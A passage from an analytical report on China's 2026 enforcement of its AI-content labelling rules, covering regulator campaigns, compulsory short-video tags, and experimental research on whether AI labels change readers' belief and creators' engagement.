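These account penalties also differed from those ByteDance received. The CAC ordered platforms to step up their inspections, and a platform can act against an account under its own user agreement without a formal regulatory decision. In its November notice on impersonation, the CAC said the accounts it listed had been dealt with under both the law and the platforms' user agreements. The account totals therefore mostly measure how much the platforms did under pressure from the regulator, and are weak evidence of how often authorities used the legal provisions on warnings and fines.

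The timing was probably deliberate. On the same day, the CAC started a month-long Spring Festival clean-up whose targets included AI misuse (Jiang, 2026, *Monthlong campaign launched to tackle AI misuse and misinformation*). The holiday began three days later.

At least one platform, Rednote, responded at once. On 13 February, it announced that it would improve its detection, add AI tags where creators had failed to, and restrict the distribution of unmarked AI content, according to TMTPost's *RedNote to Restrict Distribution of Unmarked AI-Generated Content* (2026). The restriction goes further than article 6 of the Labelling Measures, which requires a notice but does not require platforms to limit distribution. It gives creators a reason to declare AI content, provided that Rednote can detect what they don't declare. The Oxford China Policy Lab's Qian still came across many unlabelled AI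 videos on Rednote in June, so the detection evidently missed a lot.

### From accounts to generation services

People in China made more than 5 million AI audio and video clips a day in 2025, if Xinhua's figure is right. At that rate, the February total of 543,000 items is less than three hours' production. The comparison is rough because the February total may include text and pictures, but it shows how little a regulator can achieve by having posts deleted after people have seen them.

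A fault in a generation service is a better enforcement target in this respect. If Jimeng puts a correct label in every file, its users start with labelled videos, and platforms can read the metadata instead of guessing whether a video is AI-generated. The CAC did not explain why it turned to ByteDance's tools in April, but this would have been a sensible reason.

The CAC continued to act against accounts, however. Two days after the ByteDance notice, it announced a four-month campaign against AI misuse. Xinhua's *China launches campaign to rectify improper AI content production* (2026) lists targets including disinformation, harm to minors, distorted versions of classic literature and "digital swill", the CAC's term for low-grade AI content with muddled logic and harmful values. The campaign also covered the companies behind the models, but those checks concerned registration, safety reviews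 and the security of training data. Xinhua did not list labelling among the targets.

Then, on 3 May, came the action against more than 98,000 "self-media" accounts. The term refers to individuals and other non-institutional publishers on platforms such as WeChat and Weibo. Li Hongyang (2026), in *Chinese 'self-media' accounts penalized for misleading publishing*, gives three kinds of breach:

- posting about news, public policy or social events without giving a source;
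- leaving out the label on AI-generated content;
- presenting fictional or staged scenes without marking them as such.

The CAC published one total for all three types of breach, so it is impossible to tell whether AI-labelling breaches made up most of the cases or only a few. One account could also have committed more than one breach. MLex's *China cites AI labeling violations in crackdown on 'self-media' accounts* (2026) likewise lists the three together without a breakdown.

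Some summaries mentioned only one of the breaches. OECD's *China Removes 98,000 Accounts for Unlabeled AI-Generated Content* (2026), a machine-written entry in its incident database, attributes the whole total to missing AI labels. It also says the authorities removed all the accounts, whereas the CAC had reported only that they were penalised. The opening sentence of Li Hongyang's article mentions only missing sources, although the rest of the article corrects this.

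According to Li Hongyang, the AI examples in the May action included videos of primates protecting their young from crocodiles and of dogs cooking. A viewer might believe the primate videos, but hardly anyone would believe that a dog had cooked. The CAC still treated the missing label as a breach. This fits the users' duty in article 10 of the Labelling Measures, which applies whether or not the content could confuse viewers. The action does not settle what article 4 requires of generation services for obviously artificial clips.

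### Compulsory tags on short videos

The largest new labelling duty after April applies to distribution platforms. Since May, the CAC has required every short-video platform to make uploaders choose a tag before they can publish. *标签“亮身份” 治理“见实效”* (Zhang Yu, 2026), a commentary for Shanxi's provincial broadcaster, cites an industry report that counted 1.074 billion short-video users in December 2025, or 95.4% of China's internet users.

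The CAC developed the rule over about four months. In January, it began having platforms remove staged videos. In March, it had 12 platforms test the tags, and on 21 March it announced that the tags would become compulsory. It said this was because platforms' inconsistent labelling standards let invented stories, staged marketing and AI content through without a label (Yang, 2026, *China's internet regulator announces new video standards*). Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued policy standardising short video content labelling* (2026) dates the final policy to 12 May.

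According to MLex's *China orders mandatory AI, content labels for short videos across platforms* (2026), a summary of the CAC's statement, platforms had until the end of May to upgrade their systems and introduce the tags. Before December, they had to curb new untagged videos and clean up their existing libraries. The CAC threatened to penalise and publicly name platforms and accounts that did not comply.

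Platforms can add their own optional tags to the six compulsory ones. China Central Television found that Kuaishou had two, for dangerous stunts and for upsetting content, while Weibo had four. Platforms must also review new videos, add or correct tags where necessary, and warn the creators responsible.

Before the tags became compulsory, creators could ignore a platform's reminder to declare AI content. Dishonest creators can still choose "no label needed", so the tag does little to prevent deliberate deception. But they can no longer claim they forgot, which makes a false answer easier to punish if the platform notices it.

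The rule seems to work less well for videos that fit several categories. Suppose a shop uses the AI-generated flood clip from Jimeng in an advertisement for rain boots. China Central Television reported that creators must choose one tag, but it is unclear whether platforms have to let them choose two. If a platform allows only one, the shop could truthfully choose "contains marketing information" and leave viewers to assume that the flood is real. Article 10 would still require the shop to declare the AI content, so the AI tag would be the right one, but the shop could not learn this from the menu alone.

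Existing videos are probably the hardest to label. The creator of an old clip may have left the platform, and its metadata may be gone. The platform then has to decide for itself whether a scene is real, staged or AI-generated, subject to the problems of detection software. In March, according to Yang, six large platforms had already added suitable tags to about 600,000 videos and removed just over 37,000. It is not known how many of those tags were correct.

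China Central Television published its test results on 6 June, a week after the first deadline. The two platforms that failed, JD.com and Baidu's Baijiahao, had apparently missed that deadline. Both companies had taken part in the trial since March, so lack of notice is a weak excuse.

In *AI内容强制标识管理，为技术创新划定红线*, a commentary on the state-run site China.com.cn, Zhang Xiaowen (2026) reported that all the major short-video platforms had the rules in place on 14 June and were withholding videos without proper labels. JD.com and Baidu may have caught up in those eight days, but no second test is known. The commentary also gets details of the labelling standard wrong. It says that the AI label appears within the first three seconds and measures at least 5% of the picture's width, but neither detail matches the standard.

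Lexology's *China makes AI labelling a compliance priority for online platforms* (2026), a legal news item from the day after the policy, interpreted the CAC's actions as a sign of closer scrutiny of platforms, including their metadata controls. Scrutiny of platforms has clearly increased. It is less certain that the tags show closer scrutiny of metadata controls, because they depend on what creators declare. A platform could ask every creator for a tag without reading the hidden label in any file.

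Companion services have had to give the reminder since July. This duty is narrower, but it could cover private conversations in Maoxiang, which the short-video tags do not.

### What the spring and July totals count

When the CAC issued the tagging policy in May, it also published results going back to January. Yicai Global (2026) lists more than 520,000 videos, more than 68,000 accounts and 54 notices about the clean-up. *短视频内容标注*, a vocabulary column in China Daily (2026), repeats the CAC's description of the videos as staged or otherwise in breach of the rules. The videos could include AI content, but the description mentions staging first.

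The CAC reported in its July notice that, in roughly the first two months of the new policy, the main platforms had removed more than 241,000 videos for breaking the tagging rules, acted against more than 21,000 accounts, and corrected or added tags more than 1.275 million times. The last figure counts each change, so a video whose tag changed twice may be counted twice.

None of these figures is limited to AI. In its notice, the CAC named 18 accounts as examples, all of which had passed off invented or acted scenes as real. One group had posed as delivery riders, with stories such as a single father taking his child along on deliveries. Others had staged quarrels between wives and mothers-in-law, or a Bentley driver rescuing stranded newlyweds. The CAC did not mention AI in any of these cases.

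These examples are a good reason not to quote 241,000 as the number of unlabelled AI videos, though they may not be representative, since the CAC could have picked them for their emotional appeal. They also help explain why the regulator put AI content and staged scenes in the same menu, because it makes little difference to someone who sends money to a fake charity case whether the sick child was an actor or an AI image.

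The platforms muted or closed the accounts in these cases. This was a heavier consequence than any known for Jianying, Maoxiang or Jimeng, which all stayed in service. A creator who staged a rescue could lose an account and its whole audience, while ByteDance received a warning and an order to fix its labels. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the creators had set out to mislead people and the CAC did not accuse ByteDance of that. Still, small creators seem to face a greater risk of losing everything than the companies that make the tools.

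The platforms made only about one correction for every 6,000 videos uploaded between 12 May and 10 July, and some of the corrections were to older videos. This ratio is based on the Oxford China Policy Lab's figure of more than 130 million uploads a day, or about 7.7 billion over the period. The platforms probably missed many wrong tags, given how poorly they recognised altered AI pictures in the Southern Metropolis Daily test, though it may be that nearly all creators chose the right tag. The CAC has published no estimate of how many wrong tags remain, so the total of 1.275 million corrections is not enough to judge whether the policy is working.

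The CAC did not name the smaller platforms that local offices summoned over the labelling rules, or say how many there were. In April, it had named the three ByteDance products.

### The September total

The September total is the largest and has the least to do with labels. Xinhua reported that authorities had removed more than 5.61 million items in the campaign against AI misuse, which it said targeted false information, violent or vulgar content, impersonation of real people and content that infringes the rights of minors. The total could therefore include a correctly labelled sexual image of a fictional character and might exclude a harmless video with no label.

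The period the figures cover is also uncertain. The campaign was due to last four months from 30 April, which fits a report on 2 September. But the Chinese notice is about the campaign's "second phase", so the figures may leave out an earlier part. Xinhua mentioned checks on model registration and training data in April but did not include them among the targets in September, so they may have belonged to the first phase.

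The report mentions labelling but gives no figures for it. According to the CAC, AI services including ByteDance's Doubao, Tencent's Yuanbao, Alibaba's Qwen and Baidu's Ernie Bot had stepped up their compliance with the labelling rules. Xinhua did not mention Jianying, Maoxiang or Jimeng. The CAC did not publish the share of files with correct labels or how it checked them, so its statement about the four services is weak evidence of an improvement.

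Xinhua also reported that Huawei, Xiaomi, OPPO and Vivo had rechecked apps already in their stores, under stricter standards for developers. This goes beyond article 7 of the Labelling Measures, which covers only the review at listing or launch. Xinhua did not specify whether the rechecks covered labels. If they did, they would catch an app that added an AI generator after its first review, which a review under article 7 could easily miss.

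### October to early December

No further labelling case against a generation service is known from the last months of the year. The announcements that followed were about how people used AI.

On 6 November, the CAC reported on accounts that had used AI to imitate public figures. Some had copied celebrities' faces or voices to sell goods, while others had invented a story that a public figure had Alzheimer's disease, according to Xinhua. The CAC did not cite missing labels in any of the examples. It said it had also dealt with platforms where the problem was serious, but did not name them or describe the measures.

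The police have a separate campaign against rumours made with AI. On 24 November, the Ministry of Public Security's cyber bureau published ten cases of people who had used AI tools to make up and spread rumours (梁 and 郝, 2026, *公安部网安局公布10起使用AI工具编造传播网络谣言案例*). The offence in these cases was the rumour, not a missing AI label.

Under their second deadline, short-video platforms had to clean up their existing libraries before December 2026. As of 5 December, no results from the CAC are known, and no one has published a new test of whether the platforms met the deadline.

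## What labels do for readers, and the case for and against requiring them

The CAC's campaign totals count removed posts and penalised accounts, so they don't measure whether people in China are deceived less often. In answers the CAC published with the Labelling Measures, an official said labels should show which content AI generated, who generated it and where it came from. The official said this would help users recognise false information and reduce the harm from misuse of AI. Yu, the head of the regulator's technology bureau, also presented labels as a response to AI-made falsehoods, in an article translated in Geopolitechs' *CAC Tech Bureau Head on China’s AI-Generated Content Labeling Rules*.

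Readers usually get an answer only to the first question. The name of the service and the content number are in the metadata, where hardly any viewer will look. The visible label also covers only the content's origin, not its truth. The fake delivery riders in the CAC's July cases were real people on camera, while an AI-written post about washing vegetables can be entirely correct. A label therefore reduces deception only if readers notice it and draw the right conclusion.

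### Whether readers notice a label

*AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (2025), an audit of TikTok and Instagram, reports that Instagram's website showed no AI labels. Chinese platforms must put a prominent label beside the content, but no known study measures how many viewers notice it while scrolling. Experiments usually ask people to read and rate each post, so they probably overstate a label's effect in a busy feed.

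The wording of a label also matters. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025) reviews earlier research in which people correctly linked "AI generated" to AI content, but took "deepfake" and "manipulated" as signs that someone meant to mislead them. China's required wording doesn't suggest an intent to mislead, which suits a rule that covers harmless cartoons as well as fraud.

### Belief in false and true content

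An early Chinese experiment suggested that labels have almost no effect. For *Impact of Artificial Intelligence–Generated Content Labels On Perceived Accuracy*, Li and Yang (2024) collected usable responses from 800 people through Credamo, a Chinese survey platform. Everyone read four health-related texts, two accurate and two false. Half saw the texts with a yellow warning sign and the words "Content generated by AI", and the other half saw them without a label.

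The labels had no significant overall effect on perceived accuracy, credibility or willingness to share. Accurate news, for example, scored 5.67 out of 7 for accuracy with the label and 5.68 without it. The one exception was that the label made people very slightly less willing to share accurate news and very slightly more willing to share false news, for which the sharing score rose from 4.25 to 4.48. The sample was unusually well educated, with 92% holding at least a bachelor's degree.

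Another experiment on Credamo, run in almost the same weeks of 2024, found a larger effect in the wrong direction. Its 433 participants each read eight Weibo-style posts, four true and four false, all written by GPT-4. Some posts, chosen at random, had a red notice at the top labelling them as AI-generated. The notice lowered the credibility of true posts by about 0.2 points on a five-point scale and raised the credibility of false ones. The researchers suggested that some readers regard AI as objective, so the label makes a false claim look more factual to them.

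A less alarming explanation is that the label may have made readers less sure of their judgement. The researchers had chosen true posts that people rated above 3.5 and false posts that they rated between 1.5 and 2.5, so less certainty would move both ratings towards the middle of the scale and produce the same result. Lin, one of the researchers, told ScienceBlog, for *AI Disclosure Labels Reduce Trust in True Science Posts*, that their recommendations, which included adding a disclaimer to the AI label, needed more research. The experiment used only text and left out likes and reposts.

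It is hard to say why two experiments on the same survey platform disagreed. One likely reason is that Lin's participants saw labelled and unlabelled posts together, while each of Li and Yang's participants saw only one kind. Real feeds mix the two, so Lin's design is more realistic in this respect.

The best evidence on labels for images comes from Germany. In *Implied Authenticity Effect*, Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan showed 877 Instagram users 12 posts each in April 2025. Six contained real news photographs and six had images made or altered with AI. One group saw no labels. The other two groups saw labels on three of the six fakes, worded "AI-generated" for one group and "Misleading" for the other. Participants then rated whether the event in each picture had really happened.

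| Image | Change in belief, on a scale from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|
| Fake labelled "AI-generated" | Down 0.091 |
| Unlabelled fake, among people who saw labels on other images | Up 0.011, which could be chance |
| Real photograph, among people who saw labels on other images | Up 0.024 |

The drop for labelled fakes was 0.27 standard deviations, a small to medium effect. The label "misleading" worked about equally well. Pawelczyk and colleagues compare this with an American experiment by Wittenberg and colleagues, in which the words "AI-generated" had roughly half the effect. The labels in both experiments worked in the intended direction, but many people still believed the fakes.

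The other two rows relate to a common worry about labelling, that people will take a missing label as proof that an image is real. Belief in unlabelled images rose by 0.019 overall, about a fifth of the direct effect. Most of the rise seems to have come from real photographs, where more belief is a good thing, although the sample was too small to be sure.

By a rough calculation, labels reduce total belief in fakes once they cover more than about 11% of them, the point where the 0.091 drop for labelled fakes cancels out the 0.011 rise for the rest. This assumes that every fake counts equally and that these effects stay constant. Rijsbosch and colleagues found that foreign platforms had labelled 33% of the deepfakes in their sensitive categories, well above that threshold. But the calculation is probably too favourable to labelling, because the people who do most to avoid a label may also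 make the most harmful fakes.

Labels seem less effective at reducing persuasion. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) describes an experiment in which 1,601 Americans read AI-written messages about public policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some participants were told that an expert AI model had written the message, some that a human policy expert had, and some were told nothing. The messages were about equally persuasive in all three cases. "Expert AI model" is more flattering than China's label, AI生成 ("AI-generated"), but the result still makes sense because readers can judge an argument without knowing who wrote it, whereas a picture of a flood has little news value if the flood didn't happen.

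A label can also reduce trust in text that is true. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) reports an experiment on a nationally representative sample of British adults, who rated information as less accurate when it carried an AI label. The effect did not differ significantly between one-sided and balanced texts. Pawelczyk and colleagues cite earlier research that offers a partial explanation: readers who see an AI label on a headline assume a machine did all the work.

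The evidence for labelling realistic fake images is therefore much stronger than the evidence for labelling text. None of these experiments measured fraud, so it remains unknown whether labels stop people from giving money to a fake charity or lending it to a guesthouse owner who falsely claims to own a Maybach.

### What a label costs the person who posts

Labels depend partly on creators' honesty, and creators have less reason to be honest if a label reduces their audience. Carney et al. studied posts on TikTok after it introduced its disclosure policy and ran eight preregistered experiments, with plans fixed in advance. According to Science Says' *“Made with AI” gets lower engagement*, the TikTok data covered about a million posts, and posts that people knew to be AI-made received 7% to 8% fewer likes.

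Carney et al. traced the loss to a weaker bond between viewers and the creator, partly because viewers thought the creator had made less effort. They did not find that viewers thought the content was worse or that viewers disliked AI in general. Disclosures that showed more effort reduced the loss, but a standard label such as AI生成 doesn't show how much effort went into a clip.

The other evidence is mixed. The audit of TikTok and Instagram found no significant difference in engagement between labelled and unlabelled AI posts on TikTok. *The Impact of AIGC Disclosure Policy on Video Consumption and User Engagement* (Li, Dang and colleagues, 2025) compared categories with many AI videos and categories with few on a large, unnamed video platform. Its preliminary findings are that plays and likes for AI videos generally fell after the platform introduced a disclosure policy, but that AI videos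 with labels drew more engagement than those without. Li, Dang and colleagues suggest that openness eases viewers' distrust, but the creators who label their videos may instead be making better ones.

Lau's *This Video Was Made by AI* summarises an experiment in China, in which Chen, Wang and Hao showed 479 people on Credamo a screenshot of a short product video. Half also saw a headline stating that AI had generated the video. The headline made people more willing to engage with the video, even though they thought its quality was lower. Among people who considered AI very capable, the headline also raised the perceived quality. Chinese creators may therefore lose less from a label than creators elsewhere, but stated intentions about a screenshot are much weaker evidence than behaviour on a platform.

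Deng and Qian (2026) have registered a five-group randomised experiment on the question-and-answer site Zhihu, *An Economic Experimental Study on the Impact of AI Tags*, which may provide a better test of labels in China. They plan to measure clicks and likes as well as credibility.

These studies measured engagement, not earnings. A creator whose income depends on views would presumably earn less, but how much less is unknown.

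### When honesty pays

*When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal* (Wu, Zhang and Mehra, 2026) uses a formal model to analyse disclosure rules when detection is imperfect and creators face penalties for hiding AI use. To illustrate the basic idea with a much simpler calculation, suppose a label reduces a post's engagement by 7%, and being caught without one reduces it by a share L. If the platform catches a share p of unlabelled posts, creators keep more engagement on average by labelling only when p × L is more than 7%.

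The platform has to catch more than 14% of unlabelled posts if being caught halves a post's engagement, and more than 70% if being caught cuts it by a tenth. A platform with a poor detector therefore needs a heavy penalty, which does more damage when the detector mistakes someone's own writing for AI. Tang said this kind of mistake had happened.

In February 2026, Rednote gave users a stronger reason to disclose AI use by restricting the reach of undeclared AI posts. Dou (2026) reports in *Xiaohongshu to Limit Reach of Unlabeled AI Posts After Seedance 2.0 Backlash* that the restriction followed complaints about realistic videos made with ByteDance's model, including impersonations of public figures.

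Instagram recently adopted a similar policy without a Chinese-style rule requiring it. According to IT之家's *Instagram出手整治逼真AI内容* (2026), Instagram has stopped recommending realistic AI content that has no label. It notifies creators, who can regain recommendations by declaring the content or ask for a review if they think Instagram is wrong. Because a declaration lifts the restriction, a creator could hide the AI use and declare it only when caught. Instagram may also stop recommending the profiles of repeat offenders, which makes this riskier for anyone who posts often.

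### The case for making labels compulsory

Another argument for the Chinese rules, made by Zhang Xiaowen, the commentator on China.com.cn, is that the public has a right to know what AI made and to choose accordingly. This argument holds even if labels change few minds, just as a list of ingredients is useful to the minority who read it.

Zhang also argued that compulsory labels stop deception before publication instead of punishing it afterwards. Geopolitechs' *China‘s new rule requiring tech companies to label AI-generated content* describes the same idea in other countries' labelling proposals, which would build controls into the tools that generate content. This is a good argument for the duties on services like Jimeng, because if the tool adds the label, ordinary users don't have to remember to add it and dishonest users have to take an extra step to remove it.

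The argument about trust is weaker. Li Qiangzhi of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute, wrote in a commentary on Huanqiu (李, 2025) that people instinctively resist content when they cannot tell whether it is real. He expected labels to rebuild their trust and so help the industry. The German experiment partly supports this, since real photographs gained a little credibility. But labelled text tends to lose credibility even when it is true, so companies that use AI to write accurate material may not expect labels to help them.

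### Costs, harmless edits and dishonest users

Even supporters of the rules acknowledge the cost to companies, and the CAC left watermarks optional partly for that reason. Li Qiangzhi wanted the rules introduced in stages and applied differently to different technologies, companies and uses. The Labelling Measures adopt little of this. They gave everyone the same six months to comply and exempt no company for being small.

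A small generation service can probably afford to label its content, since cloud providers sell the labelling function. A small distribution platform has a harder task, because it is unlikely to have a detector as good as Douyin's.

Labels on harmless edits are a more serious problem. Zhang Xiaowen answered that the rules target malicious fakery, not normal AI-assisted work, and that clear labels save honest creators from misunderstandings. That may describe how the authorities choose their cases, but article 10 requires users to declare AI-generated content even if they mean no harm.

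The label can also hurt them by reducing engagement. *AI Content Labeling and User Engagement on Social Media* reports two online experiments that compared human-made, AI-enhanced and AI-generated content. Michael Wessel, one of the researchers, said in Copenhagen Business School's *AI labels reduce social media engagement* that engagement also fell for AI-enhanced content, though significantly less than for fully generated content. The fall was largest for emotional posts. A label that explained what AI had done would probably be fairer to someone who had only cleaned up a family video, and China's standard allows extra words in the label.

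Chinese legal experts, including Zhang Jiyu of Renmin University, have focused on what happens when a platform misjudges content. According to the Beijing Internet Court's summary of Tang's case, the platform said a human reviewer had confirmed the algorithm's finding, but the court still required an explanation that an ordinary user could understand.

Zhao Changxin, a vice-president of the court, told China Central Television that platforms should give reasons for their decisions and offer a convenient way to appeal. The court also recommended graduated sanctions, starting with a warning. These are sensible replies to the objection, but the Labelling Measures still do not require them.

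GZERO Media's *Beijing calls for labeling of generative AI* notes that American critics of compulsory watermarks had warned that people can easily remove or manipulate them. The trade in removal tools for 9.9 yuan suggests they were right to worry. The TikTok and Instagram audit raises another concern. It found only one label that a platform had added itself. Nearly all the others came from creators who volunteered the information, which fraudsters have little reason to do.

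Supporters of labelling usually reply that a rule can be useful without stopping everyone. OCPL describes compliance in China as a spectrum, with regulators trying to keep violations within a tolerable range and using repeated campaigns to deter people. Labels can work well against careless users and pranksters, who may not bother to remove them. For organised fraud, the authorities will need other methods, such as tracing payments and closing accounts.

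### Tracing and censorship

The label's content number is useful for investigating fraud, but it could also help the authorities identify people who have done nothing harmful. Article 9 of the Labelling Measures requires services to keep logs, and article 12 requires them to share labelling information and help combat related illegal activity. The Deep Synthesis Provisions also require services to verify their users' real identities. Someone who finds "JM000123" in a file could therefore take it to Jimeng's operator, which could probably connect it to an account and a named person.

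Supporters see this as a benefit. Li Qiangzhi listed tracing those responsible for illegal acts among the purposes of labelling, and a victim of a deepfake scam would probably agree. The metadata doesn't have to include the user's name, so a stranger who downloads the clip can't identify its maker from the required fields alone.

The protection against the state is much weaker. Neither article 9 nor article 12 requires a court order or limits tracing to serious crimes, and Chinese law also punishes people for spreading rumours. The authorities could use the same number to find a fraudster or someone who made a satirical video about an official. There is no known public case of them identifying someone this way, so for now the objection is based on what the rules permit. A professional fraudster is also more likely to remove the metadata than a student making a joke, so tracing may work best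 on the people who pose the least danger.

The visible label could also be used for censorship. If a platform wrongly marked a genuine video of a protest or an accident as "suspected" AI content, fewer people would probably believe it, judging by the German results. Article 10 forbids using improper labels to harm others, and the Tang ruling gives users some hope of making a platform explain itself. But videos spread much faster than court cases proceed, so most viewers would already have seen the video with the label by the time the platform removed the label.
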